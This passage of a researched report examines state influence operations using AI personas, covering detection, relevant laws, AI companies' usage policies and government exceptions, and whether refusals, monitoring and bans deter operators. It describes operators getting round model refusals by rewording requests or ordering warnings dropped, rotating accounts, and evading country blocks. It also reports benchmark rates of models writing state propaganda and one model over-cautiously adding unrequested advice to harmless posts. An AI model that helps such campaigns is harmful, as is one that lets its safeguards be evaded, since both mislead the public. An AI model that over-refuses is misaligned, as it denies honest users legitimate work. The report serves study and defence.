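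In October 2026, a new wave of Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that copies newspapers' websites, relied even more on coordination. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 50 invented people on X, most supposedly Israeli or French. Each posted once between 7 and 9 October, and the posts appeared in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts in replies to popular posts about unrelated subjects, such as sport and celebrities.

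The quoting accounts added no words of their own, so a text detector had nothing to analyse and a keyword search would miss them. They had no real personas either, since nearly all had a blank profile picture. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found them through other patterns:

- Every quoting account it sampled dated from the same eight and a half hours on 5 October.
- Their usernames typically combined a common first name, an American surname and four random characters.
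- Together they produced about 80 quote-posts a minute on a shared schedule.

Alethea estimated that the accounts made at least 150,000 quote-posts. At 80 a minute, that would take about 31 hours, so the estimate is plausible for a three-day campaign. By 10 October, only about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts. Few genuine users engaged with the posts.

These patterns show that the accounts worked together, but not that they worked for Russia. Most of their location labels pointed to Turkey, and anyone can buy accounts in bulk. Alethea's attribution relies mainly on the match with Doppelganger's earlier methods, including imitations of the same three news outlets. Somebody registered two of the new imitation sites seven seconds apart in May 2025. The American government had already traced Doppelganger to contractors directed by Russia's presidential administration.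 AI's role is less clear, although one wave of posts used an AI-generated image.

### What can outsiders still check?

Most of the studies above depend on data that Twitter once provided for free. The company published more than 141 sets of posts from state operations in 21 countries, and researchers could search the platform for ordinary accounts to compare them with. X has since ended both the releases and this search access.

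The published error rates describe old operations. The newest accounts that Luceri and colleagues studied were active in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Researchers can still collect messages from public Telegram channels, but Telegram does not publish its takedowns, so they cannot confirm which channels were fake. This is partly why Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to invent their campaigns.

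Outsiders now also depend on what is still visible when they look. Anyone who began counting Doppelganger's quote-posts on 10 October would have found about a quarter of the number Alethea estimated, and X has not published the deleted posts.

Companies that already hold large collections of data can still check some claims. After Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex that October, viral posts said that "Russian bots" supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump and Reform UK had fallen silent. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that the chart behind many of the claims measured Yandex's search-engine software, not social media accounts. Sunday posts in AfD communities had fallen by 4 per cent in a week, and changes of up to 38 per cent were normal. This removes the supposed evidence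 that the accounts were Russian, though it does not prove that every account was genuine. Few journalists or academics could have made the comparison, because it required 11 weeks of data on about a thousand accounts.

The platforms have the best data but publish no error rate for their detection systems. Publishing one could help operators, and Hays and colleagues point out that platforms may also have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, the company said that bots made up less than 5 per cent of the users it could earn money from. Musk said the share was much higher, and outsiders had no way to check who was right.

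Even a willing platform would struggle to measure its error rate. It knows which accounts it removed but not how many were fake. Appeals are a poor guide because operators can appeal too, and genuine users may give up. Academic tests have the same problem because they treat the platform's removals as correct. A detector therefore scores lower for finding a fake account that Twitter missed, and higher for flagging a real person whom Twitter removed by mistake.

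Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of removed accounts to estimate how many were genuine. Estimating how many fakes the platform had missed would take far more work. If 1 in 1,000 of the remaining accounts were fake, reviewers would have to check 10,000 accounts to find about ten fakes.

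## Which laws and company rules forbid it, and do they exempt governments?

Neither American nor EU law completely bans governments from using undisclosed AI personas. American law bars federal agencies from covert propaganda at home but lets the military run clandestine influence operations abroad. The EU now requires labels on much AI-generated content, with exceptions for national security and policing. Several large AI companies ban deceptive personas, but OpenAI and Anthropic can relax their rules for government customers.

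An undisclosed AI persona can hide both the fact that it is artificial and who is behind it. Most laws deal with only one of these. American spending law concerns the sponsor, while the EU's and China's labelling rules concern the use of AI.

### Covert propaganda inside the United States

Since 1951, Congress's annual spending laws have barred agencies from using the money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets this as banning covert propaganda, meaning material that an agency produces or pays for without disclosing its role to the audience. A federal agency that invented a citizen to praise its policies would break the ban whether or not AI wrote the posts. Labelling the persona as AI would not change this, because the audience still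 would not know that the government was behind it.

The closest precedent is a 2015 ruling by the Government Accountability Office that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda. The agency had promoted a new water rule through Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many supporters' accounts at once. It wrote the message in the voice of an ordinary person, beginning "Clean water is important to me", and the message reached about 1.8 million people. The ruling was based on the fact that those readers could not tell who had written it. The supporters were real people who had agreed to share the message, so a network of invented supporters would be a clearer breach.

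Enforcement is weak. An agency that breaks the ban must report the misspent money to the president and Congress, but GAO cannot punish anyone. In 2005 the Justice Department argued that GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch and that the ban does not cover purely informational material.

Section 2241a of Title 10, a permanent statute, puts a similar restriction on the Pentagon. Both apply only to propaganda within the United States, and neither covers a county sheriff who spends local money.

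The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, often cited as the law against domestic propaganda, covers the State Department and the agency responsible for Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. For decades, the two bodies could not distribute in the United States what they made for foreign audiences. Congress lifted that restriction in a law that took effect in 2013. They still may not spend money to "influence public opinion in the United States", and the separate ban on covert propaganda did not change, despite a common claim that the 2013 law legalised propaganda against Americans. The act now explicitly applies to no other department, so it does not restrain the Pentagon.

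### Clandestine military operations abroad

Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 is the main statute on the military's secret influence operations. It has three important parts:

- *Authority.* Congress "affirms" that the defence secretary may conduct military operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests.
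- *Place and purpose.* These operations may happen outside areas of active hostilities, and influence is one of the permitted purposes.
- *Classification.* A clandestine operation of this kind counts as a "traditional military activity".

The classification matters because the law on covert action, which governs the CIA's secret operations, does not cover traditional military activities. A covert action needs a written finding from the president, and the government must inform the congressional intelligence committees. The Pentagon instead briefs the defence committees every quarter on its clandestine information operations. The covert-action law also forbids operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. That ban does not cover traditional military activities either, so the spending restrictions are the main statutory barrier to a military campaign aimed at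 Americans.

Section 1631 doesn't mention AI or false identities, and Congress wrote that it was not approving any particular operation. But the section would probably cover overseas use of the invented internet users and AI agents on Special Operations Command's lists. Reuters cited the same act in its investigation of the Pentagon's campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine.

The spending restrictions depend on the purpose of the propaganda, so a post aimed at readers in Manila would probably not break them even if Americans also saw it.

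### Private and foreign operators in the United States

No general American law forbids running an invented person online. The Regulatory Review gives the example of "Sue Williamson", one of the supposed Americans in the Russian network built with Meliorator. The Justice Department acted against the network under economic sanctions and money laundering laws, which cover how the operators obtained and paid for their internet domains. Prosecutors have also charged foreign operatives with failing to register as foreign agents.

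Election law is even narrower. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI-generated content and said only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban applies to candidates and their agents, but not to foreign states or the private firms they hire.

Some U.S. states require bots to identify themselves. California's 2018 law forbids using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies to accounts that are almost wholly automated, so it probably doesn't cover an operator who pastes ChatGPT's comments into an account by hand. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to contest state AI laws, and according to The Regulatory Review its targets include the rules on bots.

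The First Amendment makes a broader ban difficult because it protects anonymous political speech. That objection is weaker against a rule that binds only government agencies. Congress already limits what agencies may spend on publicity, and it could extend the ban on covert propaganda to foreign audiences. The main argument against extending it is military need.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains its disclosure duties. Most of them began to apply on 2 August 2026, and an amending law adopted that summer postponed the rest, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). AI generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

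Three of the duties bear on AI personas:

- *Conversation.* Companies must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- *Generated content.* Companies must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- *Publication.* Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

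These duties fit some personas poorly. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", so a portrait of someone who never existed may not count. A ten-word comment praising a president probably does not count as informing the public. A front organisation could also have an employee check each article and then rely on the exception for editorial review, although a fictitious editor cannot take legal responsibility. An "AI-generated" label also does not identify the government that paid for the article.

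Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, including private contractors. A European defence ministry could therefore run personas abroad without breaking Article 50. A government would find it harder to argue that fake comments praising its energy minister served national security.

The other exclusion, in Article 50 itself, lifts the duties to disclose the use of AI in conversation and published content when the law authorises that use for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. A European police force could use this exception for personas like those Massive Blue sells to American police, if national law allowed it and safeguarded other people's rights.

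The Act covers operators outside the EU if people inside it use the output, so a Russian contractor who publishes unlabelled AI articles for German readers could break it. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would struggle to collect that from a contractor in Moscow. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can face fines. No regulator is known to have used Article 50 against a state, although the duties had applied for only four months by early December.

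Other EU laws focus on sponsors or platforms. Since October 2025, one has required political advertisements to name who paid for them. Another, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation and give approved researchers access to data. Neither law requires governments to disclose their own personas.

### China's labels and the rule against intervention

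China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate such content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label, and users must declare AI-generated content when they post it.

The Ministry of Public Security, one of the four bodies that issued these measures, also oversees police teams like those whose reports a user asked ChatGPT to edit. The measures mainly regulate online services offered to the public in China, so they probably do not cover posts that such teams write for foreign platforms using models run on their own computers. Chinese regulators have acted against private accounts over unlabelled content, but there is no known case against a state body.

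International law forbids states from intervening in each other's internal affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the usual test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. An intervention is unlawful if it coerces a state on a matter that state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

Many international lawyers think that propaganda alone does not coerce anyone, because the audience can ignore it. Others reply that secrecy removes part of that freedom, since voters cannot properly judge an argument without knowing that a foreign government is making it. The rule would more clearly cover a fake election official who gave voters the wrong polling date than a fake citizen who shared an opinion.

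No international court has ruled that a state broke this rule through an online influence operation, and a ruling might change little. Nicaragua won its case against the United States over armed rebels and mined harbours, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Governments usually punish the people and firms involved instead. In July 2023, for example, the EU imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog over the Doppelganger campaign.

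### What the companies forbid

An AI company can refuse service to a government agency that no foreign court could reach. The current texts vary in how clearly they forbid AI personas:

- *OpenAI.* OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.
- *Anthropic.* Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.
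- *Google.* Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December of that year.
- *Meta.* The company attaches conditions to its open-weight Llama models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, holds a copy of the 2025 terms for Llama 4.
- *xAI.* The policy of Elon Musk's AI company is undated and now has the title SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy.
- *DeepSeek and Qwen.* The Chinese police-linked reports named DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 has the MIT licence and most versions of Qwen2.5 have Apache 2.0, two standard open-source licences.

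Their operative words are as follows:

| | Influence operations | Impersonation and invented people | Undisclosed bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "deceit" and "foreign or domestic election interference" | Bans "impersonation" | No separate rule, but "deceit" could cover them |
| Anthropic | Bans concealing "the sponsorship of content" meant to influence opinion | Bans "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" that mislead people | Bans "bots that claim to be human" and requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
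| Google | Bans deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" | Bans "impersonating an individual (living or dead)" to deceive | Bans deceptive claims that content was "created solely by a human" |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Bans "disinformation" and "false online engagement" | Bans "impersonating another individual without consent" | Bans "representing" that outputs "are human-generated" |
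| xAI | Users must "be a good human" and "comply with the law" | The same general duties | The same general duties |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No ban; the licence permits use "without restriction" | No ban | No ban |
| Qwen2.5, most versions | No ban | No ban | No ban |

OpenAI clearly treats influence operations as a violation of its policy, although the policy does not contain that phrase. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed covert influence operations among the abuses it disrupts, and counted more than 40 networks of all kinds that it had reported for breaking its rules. Its early rules were more specific in one respect. According to the policy's list of past changes, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build "Tweet and Instagram generators".

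Anthropic's policy matches the known operations most closely, probably because the company rewrote it after investigating many of them. It bans networks of seemingly independent sites that hide a common source, such as the French advertising agency's invented news sites. It also bans planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up. Building or selling tools for a deceptive campaign breaks the policy too, so a vendor would violate it before any persona went online.

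Google's ban on impersonation covers an "individual (living or dead)", but the scholar Manuel Godsin never existed. His articles would more clearly break Google's rule against passing off AI-generated content as wholly human. The Russian-run radio operation in Bangui is harder to fit under most of these rules, because a real station broadcast the scripts and many of their claims were not obviously false. Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsorship covers it more directly.

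Meta used the same wording on deception for Llama 3, so CopyCop, the Russian network that altered the model, broke the licence. Using DeepSeek-R1 for the same purpose would not have broken its licence.

### Exceptions for government customers

OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and police use "without our review and approval". It can also exempt approved partners from other rules, case by case. It will not support any government customer in mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, or the evasion of legal oversight. That list does not include deceiving the public, so OpenAI could approve a foreign influence operation under its published rules.

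OpenAI's separate principles for national security work do not mention influence operations, and they do not "categorically exclude" intelligence or offensive military operations. They do rule out using AI to circumvent elections or to retaliate against people at home for exercising their rights. A government could therefore break the principles by using personas to harass its domestic critics, but it might not break them by using personas lawfully on a foreign public.

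Anthropic's policy lets the company "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions for government agencies in June 2024, it allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis and said that its ban on disinformation campaigns still applied. The current policy contains no such statement, so the public can no longer tell from it whether Anthropic's government contracts keep the ban.

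Google's policy allows exceptions when "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, but does not mention governments. Meta's Llama terms forbid military use, but in November 2024 the company said it would make the models available to American defence agencies and their contractors. xAI also supplies the Pentagon. The Chinese licences need no exceptions because they do not restrict use.

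### The Pentagon's agreements

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025 to build prototype AI agents. The Pentagon later pressed its suppliers to remove their own limits on use, and wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the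 National Security Agency would need a separate contract.

None of the published clauses mentions influence operations. Section 1631 makes clandestine influence operations abroad lawful if the proper officials authorise them, so "all lawful purposes" seems to cover them. Excluding the intelligence agencies makes little difference, because most of the military's psychological operations units belong to Special Operations Command rather than to those agencies.

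OpenAI could still block such work. It said it keeps full control over its technical safeguards, provides the models only through the cloud, and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that these measures protect its limits better than a usage policy alone. But it has not said whether the safeguards would stop a military user from using the models to write posts for invented people. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract, so outsiders could not check its claims.

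By 1 May, the Pentagon had expanded its classified AI work to eight companies, not including Anthropic, according to CSET's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). If one of them refused to support a persona campaign, the military could ask another.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two other uses of its models. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar terms, and it refused on 26 February.

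On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The decision also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, with opposite results so far:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
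|---|---|---|
| August | Federal court in San Francisco | One designation was unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | The other designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | The same appeals court | Anthropic asked all the judges to rehear the case |

The Pentagon mainly argues that the military should be able to use technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto uses that Congress and the courts allow. The appeals court held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems created a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

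Anthropic argued that Claude would not work safely or reliably in the two disputed uses, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist*. It also said the designation was retaliation for its refusal. The San Francisco judge agreed, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

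Anthropic said in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also accused Defence Secretary Hegseth of skipping the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought another company's model, so the dispute is largely about whether it could also exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

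Influence operations do not appear among the disputed uses in accounts of the negotiations or the court cases. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) lists only autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. But if the appeals court's decision stands, an AI company that refuses to let the military run personas abroad would risk losing both its Pentagon contract and its business with other Pentagon contractors.

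## Do refusals, monitoring and bans stop a state?

AI companies have blocked some requests and closed some accounts, but no published case shows that this made a state give up an influence operation. A state that loses access to one model can use another, including one on its own computers that no company can switch off. The companies' controls have done more to expose operations than to stop them, because operators who use a commercial model leave a record of their work with the company that runs it.

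### Country blocks

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. The Russians who promoted the Burke Institute, the Chinese operators who posed as Americans worried about electricity bills, and the staff of Iran's propaganda bodies all got around these restrictions by disguising their location.

The blocks may have turned away less determined people, but the companies publish no count of failed attempts. Unofficial access is also risky. In a criminal case, Anthropic found fraudulent resellers who offered cheap access to Claude, secretly connected customers to a different model and stole their login details. A government office can probably cope with these obstacles. The blocks still help the companies, which can close an account for breaking the location rule without first proving that its user deceived anyone.

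### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The clearest test of a refusal began in mid-October 2025. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. According to OpenAI, the user's draft plan had six parts:

- Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
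- Attack her position on immigration, partly by sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts in the names of invented foreign residents.
- Use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up complaints about the cost of living.
- Accuse her of far-right sympathies.
- Encourage anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from China.
- Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

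ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped responding. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described a campaign that was already running and covered the first five parts of the plan, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

The campaign's public activity fits this timetable. Somebody created a YouTube channel for it on 27 October, and an account on the art site Pixiv posted cartoons of Takaichi with the campaign's hashtag the same day. The refusal therefore delayed the launch by about two weeks at most, if at all.

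The operators also had other AI tools. Four of the five cartoons on the Pixiv account were labelled AI-generated, and OpenAI did not think its own models had made them. The refusal may have lowered the quality of the campaign. Its first hashtag was slightly unnatural Japanese, and in November the accounts switched to a more idiomatic version with the same meaning. ChatGPT or any Japanese speaker might have caught the problem earlier.

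The campaign reached almost nobody, but this is weak evidence that the refusal worked, because many Chinese campaigns fail in the same way. According to the operators' report, social media platforms did more visible damage by removing the campaign's accounts.

The user's account was still working two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI has not said when it banned the user, or whether it left the account open on purpose. If the company had closed the account in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report, and outsiders might never have connected the hashtag with the Chinese police.

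### What did operators do after other refusals?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe several other cases in which a model refused a request or raised an objection:

| Operator | What the model did | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in Bangui | Refused to name real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| The same coordinator | Pointed out political bias in a scheme for scoring staff | Gave the bias a neutral label and kept it |
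| Malaysian election platform | Identified an invented dossier as material for political defamation, and resisted wording that suggested a psychological operation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| Russian state-media worker | Marked claims as unverified | Told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed |
| Chinese data-centre operators | Refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying | Not reported |

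In the first four cases the operator changed the request and carried on. A refusal can still make the result less harmful. If the Bangui coordinator's rewritten text left out the names, the refusal may have protected those people from the security forces even though the broadcasts continued. Anthropic does not say whether the rewritten text included the names.

The Malaysian case is more discouraging. The operators stopped using some words but kept working towards the same capability, so the refusals mainly changed how they described the work.

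Many requests give a model little reason to refuse. Translating an article, correcting a letter to an editor and building a website are ordinary tasks, and the same prompt could come from a charity or a propagandist. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone. The Kenyan operator requested batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister, as a press officer might reasonably do. The deception lay in posting them as the views of 50 citizens.

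### How often do models comply?

The largest recent test is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and drops those that a fact-check finds to be true. Each week the researchers ask 17 models to write social media posts supporting 50 of these claims.

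Each request comes in four versions, from a plain instruction to a pretext in which the model plays a news influencer or a campaigner. No request mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. Another model judges each answer. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if it removes most of the harmful content.

In July 2026 the compliance rate ranged from 9 to 91 per cent. The researchers also asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, and about well-documented facts that embarrass China's government. These are some of the results:

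| Model | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78% | 97% | 97% |
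| Ministral 14B (Mistral, France) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The company that made a model mattered more than the model's size. Mistral's three models all complied at least 87 per cent of the time, and they added invented details in more than 60 per cent of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but it never exaggerated the claim and weakened it about a third of the time.

Caution can make a model less useful to honest users. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 70 per cent on uncontroversial facts, largely because it added unrequested advice about journalism, which the judge treated as weakening the post. A newer version can also be less cautious than the one before it. Claude Opus 5 complied 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor.

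Operators did not need a clever pretext to get these posts. Across the models, the plain instruction had the highest compliance rate.

The test has several limits. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect higher compliance in other languages. The judging model agreed with human reviewers 92 per cent of the time. The test measures only whether a model writes a post, not whether the company would have noticed a customer who made hundreds of such requests.

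*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) covers requests closer to running an operation, including ones for bot networks, fabricated news articles and posts to drown out a strike. ChatGPT complied with 8 of the 18 prompts, or 44 per cent. With so few prompts, the true rate for requests of this kind could be between about 25 and 66 per cent.

Even a high refusal rate adds little to an operator's costs. If a model complies with 9 per cent of requests, an operator needs about 11 requests (1/0.09) on average to get one post. The cheapest Claude model in the earlier cost comparison wrote a usable post for $0.0005. Making 11 times as many requests would raise that to about half a cent, far below the $0.44 for a post written by a person. This estimate assumes that each request has an independent chance of success, but a model may refuse some claims every time.

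The operator can also switch to a model that refuses less, so the strictest company's refusal rate is a poor measure of how hard propaganda is to produce. Repeated refusals may be more useful as a warning to the company, because an ordinary customer has little reason to ask for the same false claim 11 times.

### Monitoring

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence cases. The company found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through tips. Its monitoring can therefore find operations without outside help, including one it tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, whose government is on good terms with the United States.

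In the Burke Institute case, promotional posts written with ChatGPT led OpenAI to the front organisation they promoted. Using a commercial model for even one minor task can therefore expose the rest of an operation.

Other investigations began only after outsiders supplied a lead, as with the Bangui coordinator and the operator behind the invented scholar Manuel Godsin. The companies might have found both later, but neither report says that internal monitoring had flagged them.

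Even successful monitoring can come late. The man in Bangladesh who produced fake news for the Awami League was not working for a state, as far as Anthropic could tell. His software requested batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions, and he generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. He called the product "fake news" in his own notes, so its purpose was not hard to recognise once somebody looked.

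### Bans and returning operators

The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. If he spread the work evenly, each account handled only three or four batches, so losing one would hardly have slowed him. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it had closed before it linked them to one person. It expected him to try again and built detection around his working habits, which are harder to replace than an account.

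The ban may also have left his finished videos in circulation. A second program could schedule them on YouTube weeks ahead, so they could keep appearing after he lost access to Claude, and only YouTube could stop them. Anthropic shared what it knew with the platforms but did not report what they removed.

A more organised group can continue after a ban, as a Russian operation called "Stop News" did. When OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, it was running websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. By January 2025, its TikTok channel had an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. A year after the first report, OpenAI said it had banned another set of accounts producing material for the same supposed outlets. The original ban may have interrupted the operation only briefly, or not at all.

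The operators changed their methods. They had used AI-generated images unusually heavily but now made few. The French agency Viginum also noted that such images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their findings. The group instead used ChatGPT to write video scripts and scene descriptions, apparently for other companies' video generators.

The new videos had a small audience. The operation's main Africa account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views a video.

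OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating from Category Three to Category Two, but not because of the ban. The higher rating was based on apparent partnerships with British websites. Later research found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without the owners' knowledge. The earlier version of the operation had therefore also been less successful than it looked.

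### Sharing leads

A banned operator can open an account with a competitor, so companies need to tell each other whom they have removed. The Kenyan case, which has no confirmed link to a government, is the best example of such sharing working. OpenAI noticed a banned user trying to return and passed a tip to Anthropic, which found that the person was also using Claude. Anthropic closed the account well before the 2027 election that the posts were meant to influence.

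In another case, OpenAI made the connection too late to prevent a move to Claude. It exposed an operation called "A2Z" in 2024 and later linked it to the actor behind the influence-for-hire network that Anthropic described in March 2025. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed report had allowed it to make the connection. By then the network had already used Claude to interact with many real people.

These examples do not show how often sharing succeeds, because the companies disclose only some of their tips and do not say how many produced no result. A tip is also useless against a model that runs on the operator's own computer.

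### What can a state use instead?

A state that loses its ChatGPT accounts has several substitutes:

- *Another company's model.* The operator behind Godsin asked ChatGPT for image descriptions to use with Google's Gemini, so some operators already use several suppliers before they lose one.
- *An open-weight model.* Anyone with a powerful enough computer can keep running a downloaded model. As *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out, usage limits, account closures and filters on a company's servers do not work in that case.
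- *A model without refusals.* 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had removed.
- *People.* Unwitting local employees wrote much of the research published by Russia's front organisation in Latin America.

A state can also develop its own model or get one from a domestic company. China is best placed to do this because its companies make some of the best open-weight models. According to the police-linked user, teams in one province had already experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen. A state without a leading AI industry can use a foreign model instead, as the Russian CopyCop network does by running altered versions of an American one.

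Operators who switch to running their own models need hardware and technical staff, and may have to accept weaker writing or fewer languages. But Olejnik got small models that run on a home computer to stay in character through thousands of political replies. In ordinary comments, readers may not notice the loss of quality.

Substitution also deprives investigators of the plans, drafts and internal reports that an AI company would otherwise see.

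### Why did Chinese operators still use American models?

Given these alternatives, it is surprising that Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI called it "ironic" that they used American AI to attack American AI. It said it could not determine why they did so, but there are at least four possible reasons.

The simplest explanation for using ChatGPT instead of a local system is convenience. The data-centre operators used it for English comments, comic strips, edited photographs, login code, work reports and lists of usernames. Assembling a local system that did all of this would take some effort.

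The choice may also have been personal. In 2025 OpenAI described a different set of users with apparent links to the Chinese government, and thought their activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. Employees may use whichever tool writes best, even if their office provides a different one.

China's own censorship could also hinder its operators. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96 per cent of the uncontroversial facts but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of 200 prompts on such subjects before its Kimi model could answer. A police employee summarising what dissidents are saying might run into the same filters. The filters would not explain the posts about American electricity bills, because Chinese censors would not object to that subject.

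Finally, the operators may have had little to lose. Suppose a commercial model is worth *v* more to them than a local one, the probability of exposure is *q*, and exposure would cost them *L*. Using the commercial model makes sense as long as

*v* > *q* × *L*.

OpenAI can close an operator's account but cannot arrest anyone in China, and the operator's office can assign the work to somebody else. If exposure would do the office little harm, it can tolerate even a high chance of being exposed. Better monitoring raises that chance, while sanctions and criminal charges can increase the harm. As local models improve, operators gain less from using the companies' models. Once that advantage is close to zero, careful operators will leave and the companies will no longer be able to monitor them.

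The known cases do not show how common this choice is, because operators who are satisfied with Chinese models never appear in OpenAI's reports.

### Do the controls deter operators or catch careless ones?

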